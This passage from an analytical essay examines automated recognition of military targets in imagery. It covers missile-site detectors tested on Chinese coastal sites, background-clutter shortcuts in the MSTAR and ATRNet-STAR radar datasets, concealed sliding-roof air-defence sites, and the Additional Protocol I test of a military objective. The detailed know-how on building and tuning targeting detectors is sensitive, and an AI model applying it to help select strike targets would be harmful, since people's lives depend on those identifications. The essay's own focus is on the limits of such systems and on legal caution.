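3. Separate detectors search the tile for empty launch pads, pads of any kind, missiles, TELs, and groups of two or more TELs.
4. Software merges neighbouring detections of the same kind and ignores anything more than 150 metres from the candidate's centre.
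5. A small neural network, trained on tiles from elsewhere in China, turns the number of pads, missiles and TELs into a yes or a no.

The 354 tiles cover about 145 square kilometres. At the error rate in Cannaday and colleagues' example, the same detector would make about 1,300 mistakes instead of 780,000. Here the surroundings help by narrowing the area the software has to search.

| Method | True sites kept | False sites | Share of reports that are right |
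|---|---|---|---|
| Site detector alone | 16 | 338 | 5% |
| Best fusion that kept every site | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| Fusion with the best F-score | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| Launch pads of any kind, with a simple threshold | 13 | 9 | 59% |

Fusion that keeps every real site and cuts the false ones from 338 to 39 gives a likelihood ratio of about 9. The version that leaves 11 false sites gives a ratio of about 29. Both ratios come from candidates that had already passed the site detector, so using them doesn't count the pads twice.

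Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of detectors, counts and fusion methods and reported the one that did best on the same 16 sites, so their figures are somewhat optimistic. Luck probably contributed little to the best result, because the next four best settings that kept every site let through 43 to 50 false ones. Somebody searching a different coast would still have to pick a setting without knowing where the sites are.

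The version with 11 false sites has the better F-score but is the worse choice for most purposes. Going from 39 false sites to 11 saves a reviewer about half a minute at the novices' pace, but misses one more missile site. Checking time matters more over a much larger area. If all of China produced candidates at the rate of the 2017 search, which it surely wouldn't, a reviewer would need 76 hours to check about 225,000 of them. At 55 candidates per coast-sized area, the checking would take two hours.

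### The missile detector that could not use the pad

Reviewers work down a ranked list, so Cannaday and colleagues also measured where the 16 true sites came among the candidates. Their average rank was 63 using the site detector's score alone, compared with 8.5 for a perfect ranking. The team then added each component's score to the site's score and ranked the candidates again.

The detectors for missiles, TELs and TEL groups came in two versions, trained on different negative examples. In the first, the negative examples came from land near the sites but outside them. The terrain matched, as in 2017, but these examples had no launch pads. Missiles generally sit on pads, so a detector could learn to report a missile whenever it found a pad. In the second version, the negative examples included empty pads, so reporting a missile at every pad would produce errors in training.

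| Score added to the site's score | Average rank, no pads among the negatives | Average rank, pads among the negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 43.6 | 79.1 |
| TELs | 28.1 | 28.8 |
| TEL groups | 47.3 | 51.6 |

The true sites ranked higher with a missile detector that could use the pad than with no missile detector, and lower with one trained to disregard the pad. Cannaday and colleagues explain that the new examples in effect train the detector to ignore the background and concentrate on the smaller object. A detector that also responds to pads raises the score of every real site, whether or not missiles are present. One that responds only to missiles adds nothing to the score of a site whose missiles are away or covered, and it may raise the score of a false site with a row of long, thin sheds.

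But the missile result could have other causes. The new negative examples for missiles included TELs as well as pads, so the detector also stopped raising the scores of sites where launch vehicles were standing. The team also increased the number of negative examples per missile from about 1.3 to 3.3, which tends to make a detector report fewer targets. That alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since the TEL detector had a larger increase and its results hardly changed. With only 16 sites, two or three that fell a few hundred places could account for most of the difference.

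The TEL detector's results are more encouraging for finding launchers. It helped about as much when the negatives included pads as when they didn't, so it seems to have learned something about the vehicle. It was also the most useful single addition. Yet when the team added all the scores together with hand-set weights, it gave pads a weight of 4, TEL groups 2, and missiles, single TELs and the site score 1 each. With the detector for pads of any kind, these weights improved the average rank from 17.9 to 15.9, the best result in the study. With the detector for empty pads, they worsened it from 20.3 to 22.9.

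### Part of a site, context for a launcher

A launch pad is part of a missile site, so a site detector that responds to pads is responding to its target. For a launcher detector, the pad is context, as a revetment is. Cannaday and colleagues used their "missile" detector to rank sites, and its reliance on pads helped with that task. The average rank of 79 against 44 does not show which version is better at finding missiles.

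They could have checked this by running both versions on their 3,910 pictures of empty pads and counting the reported missiles, a variant of the empty-revetment test. In the ordinary tests on held-back pictures, the version that could use the pad found 99.8 per cent of missiles and the other found 97.4 per cent. A developer who relied on those results would choose the version more likely to report a missile on an empty pad.

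An analyst may not be able to tell from a launch pad what kind of weapon would use it. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes more than 80 pads in the desert that mobile missile launchers or air-defence batteries might use. If both use similar pads, the pad's likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. The analyst would then have to rely on other evidence, such as the arrangement of the pads or the radars nearby.

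The system from Missouri can support the claim that a place is a missile site, but not that it holds a launcher now, because its labels include inactive sites and its pictures came from a commercial base map that combines images from different dates. In the fusion result with the best F-score, 15 of the 26 places (58 per cent) are sites. If one real site in four holds launchers on a given day, the probability that one of these places holds a launcher is only about 14 per cent.

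The chance that a given pad is occupied falls further when a battery has more pads. *China's Air Shield Opposite Ladakh* (Ayoush, 2026) maps eight permanent sites in western Tibet and southern Xinjiang, some of which have several prepared firing positions joined by internal roads. Launchers can move among the positions, and Ayoush notes that imagery alone can't confirm which are occupied. If a battery of four launchers has twelve pads, a randomly chosen pad is empty two times in three.

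Software that tracks launchers at known sites can use the site as explicit context. Scale AI's *SAM Introduction* describes such software, which the company built with US Air Force funding to detect two older Soviet-designed missile systems. One detector finds the site and draws a box around it, and another looks for launchers, missiles, radars and other vehicles only inside the box, so that a car park next door doesn't produce false alarms. Scale AI also distinguishes occupied sites from operational ones, because a site with launchers but no radar may be occupied without being able to fire. The arrival of a radar is therefore a reason to alert someone.

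The system also gives the network a map of where an analyst marked objects in an earlier image. The company reports that this improved detection of all four kinds of object. But the system is meant to detect movement, and a map of old positions makes the network more likely to report a launcher that has since left. Testers should measure the gain separately for objects that have moved and for positions that have emptied.

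The Missouri fusion allows circular reasoning. An analyst may trust a doubtful TEL because it is on a highly ranked site, even though the same TEL helped raise that site's rank. The doctoral thesis *Information fusion for robust detection of scarce features/objects* continues this work, treating TELs as targets in their own right and merging the outputs of several detectors to find them. This at least gives each TEL a score that an analyst can compare with the site's.

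### Sliding roofs

Static air-defence sites across China have shared a circular layout, in which launchers drive out of garages to open positions. *China Building SAM Sites That Allow Missiles To Be Fired From Within*, published by the defence news site TWZ in October 2025, describes two sites in Tibet, in Gar County and near Pangong Lake, that depart from this layout. Each has a heavy perimeter wall and four hardened shelters with sliding roofs, so a launcher can fire without leaving cover. Business Today (2025) adds that each shelter appears able to hold two launch vehicles.

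Nobody seems to have published a test of the Missouri detectors on these sites, but the sites' design removes most of the features the detectors use. There is no ring of open pads for the site detector to find. If it reports nothing, the software never cuts out a tile, and the detectors for pads, missiles and TELs never run. If the site does get through, the roofs hide the launchers, and a fusion network that has learned to expect pads and vehicles will probably reject it. Each added requirement that removed false sites on the coast therefore makes the software more likely to miss a real site of this design.

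The half-ring site showed that the network can tolerate some variation, but four trapezoidal buildings behind a wall differ much more from the regular rings. Worldwide training data might help because it contains many irregular sites, though it would probably cause more false alarms on the coast. A developer can estimate the risk before the next design appears by training the detector on the regular rings alone and counting how many of the irregular sites it misses.

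The people who identified the Tibetan sites used context more flexibly. The Gar County site had apparent radar positions and channels that might carry cables, and one satellite image showed two of the roofs open over what looked like launchers for the HQ-9, a long-range Chinese air-defence missile. The site near Pangong Lake had no visible radar positions, but its main buildings closely matched those at Gar County, so TWZ concludes that the two sites have the same purpose. The identification of the Pangong Lake site therefore rests partly on that of the Gar County site, and the inference would fail if the Chinese army used the same building plans for another kind of unit.

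A sliding roof doesn't identify an air-defence site. In July 2026 TWZ described rectangular sliding roofs about 20 metres long at a Chinese missile test base. InternetUA's *У Китаї виявили секретний військовий об’єкт* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Eli Tirk, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, thought missile defence an unlikely purpose, partly because the base belongs to the Rocket Force and partly because no characteristic radars stood nearby. The absence of radars is some evidence against missile defence at a finished site, but it would be weaker evidence at one still under construction, as Pangong Lake was.

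Covers can also reveal a site. Chinese crews put shelters over missile silos during construction, and these led analysts to three suspected silo fields, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. An account published by the Carnegie Corporation of New York compares the inflatable domes to those that cover tennis courts in winter. A dome like this in a suburb probably does cover a tennis court, but almost nobody else puts one up in an empty desert, so the domes there were strong enough evidence for researchers to find three more fields within a month.

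Armies have more reason to vary their layouts as this kind of search gets easier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that US forces' movements are also becoming harder to hide as private Chinese firms apply better AI to satellite images and to flight and shipping data.

If China builds more sliding-roof sites, developers can train a detector on them, and it may work well because hardened shelters with moving roofs are uncommon. However, it would detect the shelters, not the launchers. Imagery can show that an open pad is empty, but a closed roof looks the same whether or not there is a launcher under it, and TWZ points out that an enemy may spend valuable weapons on empty structures. If a battery of four launchers had two sites like the one in Gar County, with eight shelters and room for sixteen launchers in total, at least half of the shelters would be empty at any time.

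## Background clutter in the MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR vehicle tests

The vehicles in the public MSTAR radar images were parked on particular patches of grass for no tactical reason, unlike a launcher that an army parks on a launch pad. Yet a network can often identify the vehicle from the grass alone. ATRNet-STAR, a much larger dataset that Chinese researchers built to replace MSTAR, has the same problem.

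### Parked vehicles on flat grass

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) was a US military research programme of the 1990s. An aircraft carrying a Sandia National Laboratories radar imaged parked vehicles from all sides, keeping the beam on one spot at a time. The usual test has ten classes: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a self-propelled gun, an anti-aircraft gun, a lorry and a bulldozer. Developers usually train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees, as in the compression study.

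In this test, the training and test images of a class show the same individual vehicles, as Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) point out in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*. They often show the same ground too. If a T-72 stays parked while the aircraft makes one pass at 17 degrees and another at 15, the grass around it appears in both sets, while the BMP-2 stands on a different patch. Researchers have to infer this from the images, because the collection details that might explain the link are not public, according to Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*

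The scenes are all flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and water content of vegetation change how the ground scatters radar waves. T-72 crews have no more reason than BMP-2 crews to prefer damp grass, so the link between vehicle type and background in the data is an accident of how the images were collected.

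The problem affects much of the published research. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than half of SAR target recognition studies still rely on MSTAR, on which deep networks score about 99 per cent. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses its images for a newer kind of model that answers questions about them in words.

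### Early warnings about the clutter

Schumacher and Rosenbach's *ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR* (2004) compared classification results on MSTAR with results on a dataset from the British defence company QinetiQ. According to Shaya, this paper and a second one in 2005 showed that several recognition methods reached high scores by using clutter shared by the training and test images, and warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions.

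Liu and colleagues describe the QinetiQ collection as less idealized than MSTAR, with 4,006 images of nine vehicle types, off-centre vehicles and stronger clutter.

Later experiments measured this effect in neural networks. Shaya's review cites Zhou and colleagues, who trained a network on clutter alone and scored over 40 per cent on MSTAR. It also cites Heiligers and Huizing, whose network scored 97.6 per cent and relied mainly on clutter for six of the ten classes.

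### Hiding one region at a time

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, trained one network on whole MSTAR images. They then used existing outlines of the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter to black out every combination of these regions in the test images. The table gives the percentage of test images the network still classified correctly, for all ten classes and for four of them.

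| Regions left visible | All classes | BTR-70 troop carrier | ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | D7 bulldozer | ZIL-131 lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Shadow and clutter | 27 | 29 | 4 | 0 | 97 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33 | 5 | 99 | 87 | 34 |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65 | 98 | 72 | 15 | 74 |
| Vehicle only | 34 | 6 | 99 | 88 | 36 |
| Clutter only | 23 | 70 | 4 | 0 | 97 |
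| Shadow only | 16 | 2 | 4 | 80 | 48 |

Hiding the clutter lowered average accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the effect varied widely between classes. The network recognized the anti-aircraft gun from the vehicle alone, but it recognized the BTR-70 from clutter in 70 per cent of cases and from the vehicle in 6 per cent. The full-image scores for these two classes, 99 and 100 per cent, do not show this difference.

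The network's 97 per cent score on the lorry from clutter alone is probably misleading. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may default to the lorry's label, "ZIL", when uncertain, which would give it a high score on lorry images however little they showed.

Blacking out a region also creates an image unlike any in the training data, so some of the lost accuracy comes from the black patch rather than the missing information. In *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) replaced the clutter in MSTAR test images with black and, separately, with real clutter from other parts of the MSTAR collection. Across six networks, accuracy fell by 56 to 86 percentage points with black and by 48 to 73 with real clutter. Each network lost more with black, but real grass from the same radar still caused large losses.

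### Dividing the credit between regions

Belloni and colleagues' percentages don't add up to anything, because the regions interact. The clutter is worth 13 points more than a guess if it is the only visible region, and 65 points if the vehicle and shadow are already visible. Li and colleagues therefore used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It averages how much a member adds over every order in which the team could assemble. With three regions, clutter (C), vehicle (V) and shadow (S), and with *v* for the result when only the listed regions are visible, the clutter's value is

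⅓[*v*(C) − *v*(none)] + ⅙[*v*(C,V) − *v*(V)] + ⅙[*v*(C,S) − *v*(S)] + ⅓[*v*(C,V,S) − *v*(V,S)]

In Belloni and colleagues' averages, for example, if a blank image gets the right answer 10 per cent of the time, the clutter's value is ⅓ × 13 + ⅙ × 31 + ⅙ × 11 + ⅓ × 65, or 33 points. The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the vehicle and 13.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to the 88 points between a guess and the score for the full image, so the clutter's share is 38 per cent.

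Li and colleagues applied the rule to a network's score for the true class and filled hidden regions with faint noise. For a network designed for radar images, the clutter's share was 36 per cent, close to the figure above. Across eight networks, the share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent and was highest for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern design pre-trained on photographs.

Li and colleagues also looked for the cues the networks were using. One was the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it. The ratio differed from class to class but was nearly the same in each class's training and test images, so a network could partly identify a vehicle by how much it stood out from the grass. When they rescaled the clutter at random so that every class had a similar ratio, the networks relied less on the clutter. The larger networks still used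 it heavily. Li and colleagues attribute this to the clutter's texture, since rescaling leaves the pattern of bright and dark points unchanged.

The shares show what raises the score of the correct class on MSTAR. They don't show how far accuracy would fall on other ground. Researchers have to measure that drop by changing the ground.

### ATRNet-STAR and its random split

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology criticize MSTAR for its ideal conditions and for the false link between its targets and backgrounds. To build ATRNet-STAR, they spent nearly two years using a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, on sandstone, on bare soil and in woodland, from four depression angles. They count 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this total includes each radar view twice, in two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 distinct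 views.

Adding scenes doesn't break the link between a vehicle and its ground if each vehicle stays in its own spot within a scene. Liu and colleagues write that they moved the vehicles only occasionally because of the time and cost. One of their two standard tests assigns 70 per cent of the chips at random to training and the rest to testing. The radar recorded each view in four polarizations, which differ in the direction in which the transmitted and received waves vibrate. If the split assigned each chip separately, there was a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the three other images of a test chip's view, showing the same vehicle on the same ground, was in the training set.

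For their harder scene-change test, Liu and colleagues trained on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on the city, the factory and woodland. Ten networks scored between 12.9 and 33.6 per cent, although some had scored above 90 on the random split. Liu and colleagues attributed the low scores to interference from the background but had not tested the background separately.

### Shaya's controls

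Shaya did test it, in a single-author preprint. For each chip, software centres a square on the vehicle and makes one of four inputs: the whole chip, the chip with the square blacked out, the square with everything else blacked out, or only a map of which pixels the mask covers. Shaya trained and tested a separate copy of ConvNeXt-Small on each kind of input. ConvNeXt-Small is a larger relative of the network that used clutter most in Li and colleagues' study. Every figure is an average of three training runs.

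The fourth input, the mask-position control, checks whether the position of the black square reveals the vehicle's class. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR sit off-centre in their chips, so the square moves from chip to chip. If its position correlated with class, a network could score well on the background input by locating the square. The square is the same size in every chip, so it can't reveal the vehicle's length. MSTAR vehicles are always centred, so the control doesn't apply there.

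| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle square only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | not needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the black square was 96 pixels wide in a 128-pixel chip, leaving only a 16-pixel border of ground visible. Shrinking the square to 64 pixels exposed more ground near the vehicle but raised accuracy only slightly, to 74.9 per cent, so the information is spread across the ground rather than concentrated beside the vehicle.

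On ATRNet-STAR's random split, a network given only the background identified 63 per cent of vehicles correctly, 25 times the accuracy of guessing. Vehicle position accounts for very little of that accuracy. Recognizing which of the five scenes an image shows helps slightly, because only 11 of the 40 types appear in woodland and on bare soil, but a network using only the scene would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The network must have used something much more local, such as the particular stretch of ground where each vehicle stood.

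The background was nearly useless for identifying vehicles in new scenes. The background-only network's accuracy fell to 6.9 per cent, from 75.6 per cent on held-back chips from its training scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent. Accuracy rose in all three, though by only about 4 points in woodland. The network trained on whole chips had evidently learned something about the ground that misled it in new scenes.

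The background explains only part of the failure. Whole-chip accuracy fell by 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones, and removing the background recovered 8 of them. The vehicle-only network still fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues report that buildings and roadside trees also cast radar shadows over the vehicles, and that nearby trees add their own echoes. Even a network that had learned the vehicles perfectly on open sandstone would have trouble with a car half hidden beside a factory wall.

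The 8 points also need some caution because results on this test depend heavily on training details. Liu and colleagues got 16.5 per cent from a ConvNeXt network on whole chips, and Shaya got 22.8. But Shaya compared networks trained in the same way, and the three runs varied by less than a point. The MSTAR result repeats an old finding, but nobody seems to have independently repeated the ATRNet-STAR results yet. Shaya has published the code, and the AI model Claude helped write both the code and the text.

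### Two networks, two questions

A network trained on only the vehicle square scored 98.5 per cent on MSTAR, and a separate network trained on whole chips scored 99.1 per cent. The first result does not show that the second network relies on the vehicle, because training on whole chips could reinforce any cue that led to the right answer, including the outer ground.

Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole images, and its accuracy fell to 34 per cent when the clutter and shadow were removed. Some of that drop comes from the unfamiliar black pixels, but Peng and colleagues' networks also lost about half their accuracy or more when other real grass replaced the original grass. So although the vehicle contains enough information to identify it, a network trained on whole images may use little of that information.

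The name "vehicle only" is also inexact. Dong and colleagues put MSTAR vehicles at roughly 40 by 40 pixels, so more than 60 per cent of a 64-pixel square lies outside the vehicle's box. In ATRNet-STAR the median box is 45 by 45 pixels and the square is 80 by 80, so about two thirds of the square is surroundings.

The same argument also applies in reverse, and it weakens Shaya's claim that a foundation model relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. A foundation model is a large network pre-trained on general data that others adapt to specific tasks. Shaya repeated the tests with one called SARATR-X, which was pre-trained by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. On whole chips it matched ConvNeXt, with 99.1 per cent on MSTAR and 91.3 on ATRNet-STAR's random split. On background alone it did better than ConvNeXt in every run, with 79.2 per cent against 73.3 on MSTAR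 and 67.5 against 63.3 on ATRNet-STAR.

The experiment shows that SARATR-X can get more out of the background when it has nothing else, but not whether it uses the background more when the vehicle is visible. The scene change is better evidence on that question. Removing the background there helped SARATR-X by 9.3 points, from 16.8 to 26.1, and ConvNeXt by 8. The difference is small and comes from one foundation model and one training recipe. Shaya suggests that practice in filling in hidden terrain teaches a network to model ground texture well, which is plausible but untested. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that pre-training on radar images will fix the problem.

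Testers have to keep a trained network fixed and change the surroundings to find out what it uses. Background-only scores are still useful because they show, before deployment, that a dataset contains a shortcut. Shaya recommends publishing them next to every accuracy figure, which takes two extra training runs per test.

### When the viewing angle becomes a cue

Like the ground, the angle from which the radar looks down can be linked to a class by accident. Shaya also tested this angle, holding the amount of training data constant. On ATRNet-STAR, accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Training on more angles did not help, because it left fewer chips for the angle that mattered.

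Shaya then simulated an incomplete military reference library. All 40 types had training images at one angle, but only 30 also had images at the angle used in the test. For the other ten, accuracy was 9.0 per cent when the two angles differed by 45 degrees, compared with 22.4 per cent when none of the 40 types had images at the test angle. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of the ten types' chips to one of the 30 types it had trained on at that angle, while random guessing would have assigned 75 per cent.

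The classifier seems to have learned that an image that looks like a 60-degree view must show one of those 30 types. A user would get no warning, because accuracy on the 30 types at that angle was 69 per cent and the classifier confidently labels the missing vehicles as other vehicles. This shortcut is easier to guard against than the reliance on grass, because the viewing angle is known, whereas nobody has a comparable measurement of how unfamiliar a patch of ground is. The system can withhold a label, or send the chip to an analyst, whenever the library's nearest image of a candidate type comes from a very different angle.

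### Removing the background

If the ground misleads the network, designers can cut it out of the image. Heiligers and Huizing trained and tested on the vehicle's outline alone and got 97.2 per cent on MSTAR, according to Shaya, so removing the background reduced accuracy very little in that test. But the outline is difficult to draw. The usual MSTAR outlines come from projecting a three-dimensional model of the vehicle onto the image, which requires knowing what the vehicle is. Software that finds the outline from the image alone makes mistakes that depend on the background. Peng and colleagues compared the options on one network, ResNet18. The last two columns show how many points of accuracy each version lost.

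| Training method | Ordinary test | Loss with real clutter from elsewhere | Loss with brighter clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 98.4% | 56.7 | 51.0 |
| Outline from a known vehicle model | 97.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Outline found by software | 95.2% | 40.9 | 44.8 |
| Contrastive training | 97.1% | 1.1 | 17.5 |

The perfect outline isn't available in the field, and the realistic one left most of the weakness it was meant to remove. Shaya's square is cruder but needs only the vehicle's position, which a detector already supplies.

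Another remedy is to vary the clutter in training so that it no longer predicts the class. Geng and colleagues, whom Shaya cites, saw accuracy fall to between 50 and 60 per cent when they swapped the clutter in MSTAR test images, and used swapped clutter as extra training material. The contrastive training in the table goes a step further:

1. Peng and colleagues start with a network that already does well on ordinary images.
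2. For each training image, they make a copy that keeps the vehicle and its shadow. In 80 per cent of the copies random noise replaces the clutter, and in the rest they leave it blank.
3. The network processes both versions, and training penalizes it for wrong labels on either.
4. Training also penalizes any difference between the network's internal features for the two versions, most heavily for the features that changed most.

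Step 4 raised accuracy on images with real new clutter by over 4 points compared with only adding the altered copies to the training set. Across six networks, the accuracy lost to new clutter fell from 48–73 points to less than 5, and the clutter's Shapley share dropped below 10 per cent. Accuracy on the ordinary test ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 1.3. The method needs exact outlines only for the training images, where the vehicles are known.

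This is the strongest result among the remedies, but the replacement clutter came from the same programme and radar. None of it resembles ATRNet-STAR's factory, where the surroundings partly cover the vehicle. The general-purpose networks also lost 17 to 22 points when the clutter got brighter, even after the extra training. Peng and colleagues also warn that a network that focuses on the vehicle may be easier to fool by tampering with its appearance.

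Dong and colleagues use causal reasoning to try to remove the background's influence. They treat the background as a confounder, a factor that creates a misleading association, and add a second network that weights each internal feature. The weights are meant to strengthen features of the vehicle and suppress features of the ground. On the standard MSTAR test, accuracy rose from 92.8 to 98.6 per cent for VGG16, an older general-purpose network, and from 98.4 to 99.2 per cent for a network designed for radar. Accuracy also improved at a steeper viewing angle and on other variants of the T-72.

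These gains are weak evidence that the method ignores the background. The second network learns from the same vehicle labels as the first, and its training objective does not separate ground features from vehicle features. If the ground predicts the class, as it does in MSTAR, strengthening ground features would lower the training error too. Dong and colleagues did not test on new terrain or with swapped clutter. The improvement may come from adding a second large network.

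*Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) proposes separating vehicle and clutter features without any outlines, and claims state-of-the-art results on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. The scene-change split is the relevant test of this separation, because a network that kept the clutter features could also score highly on the random split.

### What the remedies throw away

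On MSTAR these methods discard no useful evidence, because the grass in its images does not help identify a T-72 anywhere else. MSTAR is therefore a poor test of the harm they can do. In a collection where launchers did shelter in revetments, the square crop would cut off most of the wall. Contrastive training would leave the wall in the picture but teach the network to give the same answer with or without it. Both methods would lose the evidence that raised the probability of a launcher from 17 to 86 per cent in the invented district.

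That loss can be acceptable if an analyst or a hand-written prior adds the evidence from the wall afterwards, with a ratio that suits the district. This works only if the classifier ignores the wall, so testers would have to show it the same vehicle with and without one.

Clutter swapping could also preserve useful context. If designers pasted vehicles onto different kinds of ground in the proportions they expect in the field, the network would learn roughly those proportions. Matching the pasted ground for terrain, as the Missouri team did with its negative examples, would keep other differences out. But pasting is harder with radar than with photographs, because a pasted wall doesn't cast a radar shadow on the vehicle or bounce echoes off it as a real wall would. Shaya lists pasting among the methods still to be tried, along with dimming the background in steps and penalizing attention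 outside the vehicle's box.

### The shadow

A vehicle's radar shadow is evidence about the vehicle but falls on the background, so a designer who crops an image has to decide separately whether to keep the shadow.

The shadow holds a good deal of information. Heiligers and Huizing got 77.0 per cent on MSTAR from a network given only shadows. Belloni and colleagues' network, trained on whole images, got 16 per cent from the shadow alone, which reflects how much that network used shadows rather than how much information they contain. It recognized 80 per cent of bulldozers and 48 per cent of lorries by their shadows, but no T-72 tanks. Belloni and colleagues add that blacking out shadows may understate how much the network needs them, since shadows are already dark.

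The remedies treat shadows differently. An outline drawn tightly around the vehicle removes the shadow, and a 40-pixel crop removes most of it. Peng and colleagues deliberately keep it. Shaya's square includes part of the shadow and leaves the rest in the background, which makes the MSTAR result slightly harder to interpret. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow about 9 metres long at 15 degrees, and the 64-pixel square reaches at most about 10 metres from the vehicle's centre, so the end of the shadow can fall outside it. The 96-pixel square leaves much less shadow in the background, but the background-only network's accuracy barely changed, so the network probably wasn't using shadow.

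Shadows are unreliable evidence for different reasons than grass is. Their length changes with the viewing angle, but the system knows that angle, so software can correct for the change or ignore the shadow. Slopes, ditches and woods are harder to correct for. In ATRNet-STAR's cluttered scenes, Liu and colleagues found that vehicles' shadows were less distinct than in MSTAR and that buildings' shadows sometimes covered the vehicles. A network that learned tank shadows on flat grass could mistake part of a building's shadow for the vehicle's, even if its designers had removed all the clutter.

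## The legal test of a military objective

Removing the ground from a radar chip only slightly reduces a recognizer's accuracy in identifying the vehicle. But it could remove information needed to judge whether an object may lawfully be attacked, because the law of war defines many lawful targets partly by their location and use.

The definition comes from Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Its first paragraph, as *Additional Protocols (1977) to the Geneva Conventions (1949)* (2022) prints it, forbids attacks on civilian objects and defines these as everything that is not a military objective. The second paragraph sets two conditions for a military objective:

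1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it, wholly or in part, offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

The object has to meet both conditions at the time of the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets this body of law, stresses this timing in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). If destroying an object does not yet offer, or no longer offers, a definite advantage, the object is civilian and attacking it is unlawful.

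### Tank, bridge, hotel, house

A tank is a military objective by nature, because it is built for fighting and contributes to military action wherever it stands. The ICRC puts weapons, military radars, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships in the same group. The second condition, that attacking the object must offer a definite military advantage, still applies to all of them. A tank that burned out last week still looks like a tank from the air, but an attacker gains no military advantage by hitting it again.

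A bridge can be a military objective because of its location. If it carries an enemy column's only road to the front, destroying it stops the column. An identical bridge on a farm track that no army needs is a civilian object. A bare hill can also qualify by its location, although it has no military feature that a recognizer could learn.

Purpose means intended future use. If an army requisitions a hotel on Monday for a regiment that will arrive on Friday, the hotel may be an objective by purpose on Wednesday, even though it is empty. To establish this, the attacker has to find out what the enemy intends, and images rarely show signs of that intent.

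Use means present use. A hotel becomes an objective by use when a regiment moves in, and becomes a civilian object again when the regiment leaves for good. A house becomes one when soldiers fire from its upstairs window. Lawyers may disagree about whether a bridge that troops are about to cross belongs under location or purpose, but this makes no difference because any one of nature, location, purpose and use is enough.

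Surroundings and use help make the bridge, the hotel and the house targets, whereas the revetment in the invented district was only evidence that a vehicle was a launcher. The enemy column's route helps make the bridge a military objective, so it counts as a feature of "military objective by location" even under the causal test in *Probing the Probes*, which the revetment failed.

A sensor's record of the surroundings is usually still only evidence. Sandbags in a window suggest that soldiers are using the house, but the soldiers may have left yesterday, or a family may have stacked the bags to stop shell splinters. The house's legal status changes because soldiers fire from it, and the sandbags bear on that status only through their likelihood ratio.

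### The presumption in case of doubt

Article 52's third paragraph covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using such an object to contribute to military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not.

This presumption governs what an attacker must do when the evidence leaves doubt, whereas a base rate is the share of houses in a district that are firing positions. The base rate may be high in a street where troops are fighting, but the presumption applies there as it does in a quiet suburb. It covers only objects that normally serve civilians, so it does not cover tanks. An attacker who doubts whether a vehicle is a tank or a combine harvester must still resolve that doubt.

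The article sets no numerical limit on doubt. The ICRC describes the decision as an assessment of whether there are enough indicators to warrant an attack, and holds that the definitions of lawful targets can't be reduced entirely to a quantitative formula. A recognizer's threshold is such a formula. Even with a well-calibrated score of 0.86 for "launcher", a commander can't tell from the score alone whether the remaining doubt is small enough. The earlier rule that weighs the consequences of a miss against those of a false alarm doesn't settle this either, because it could justify a strike on very weak evidence if the target were valuable enough. The presumption exists to rule that out for houses and schools.

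### What a correct label leaves open

| Criterion | Correct label | What an attacker still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Tank | Whether it still works, who holds it now, and what destroying it would achieve |
| Location | Bridge | Whether an army's movements depend on it |
| Purpose | Hotel | Whether an army has decided to move in |
| Use | House | Whether anyone is fighting from it now |

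Correctly identifying an object's type therefore establishes at most its nature. That is most of what the legal test requires for a tank, but almost none of it for a house. If a regiment moves into a hotel and later leaves, software that labels the building "hotel" throughout is right every time, even though the building's legal status changes twice.

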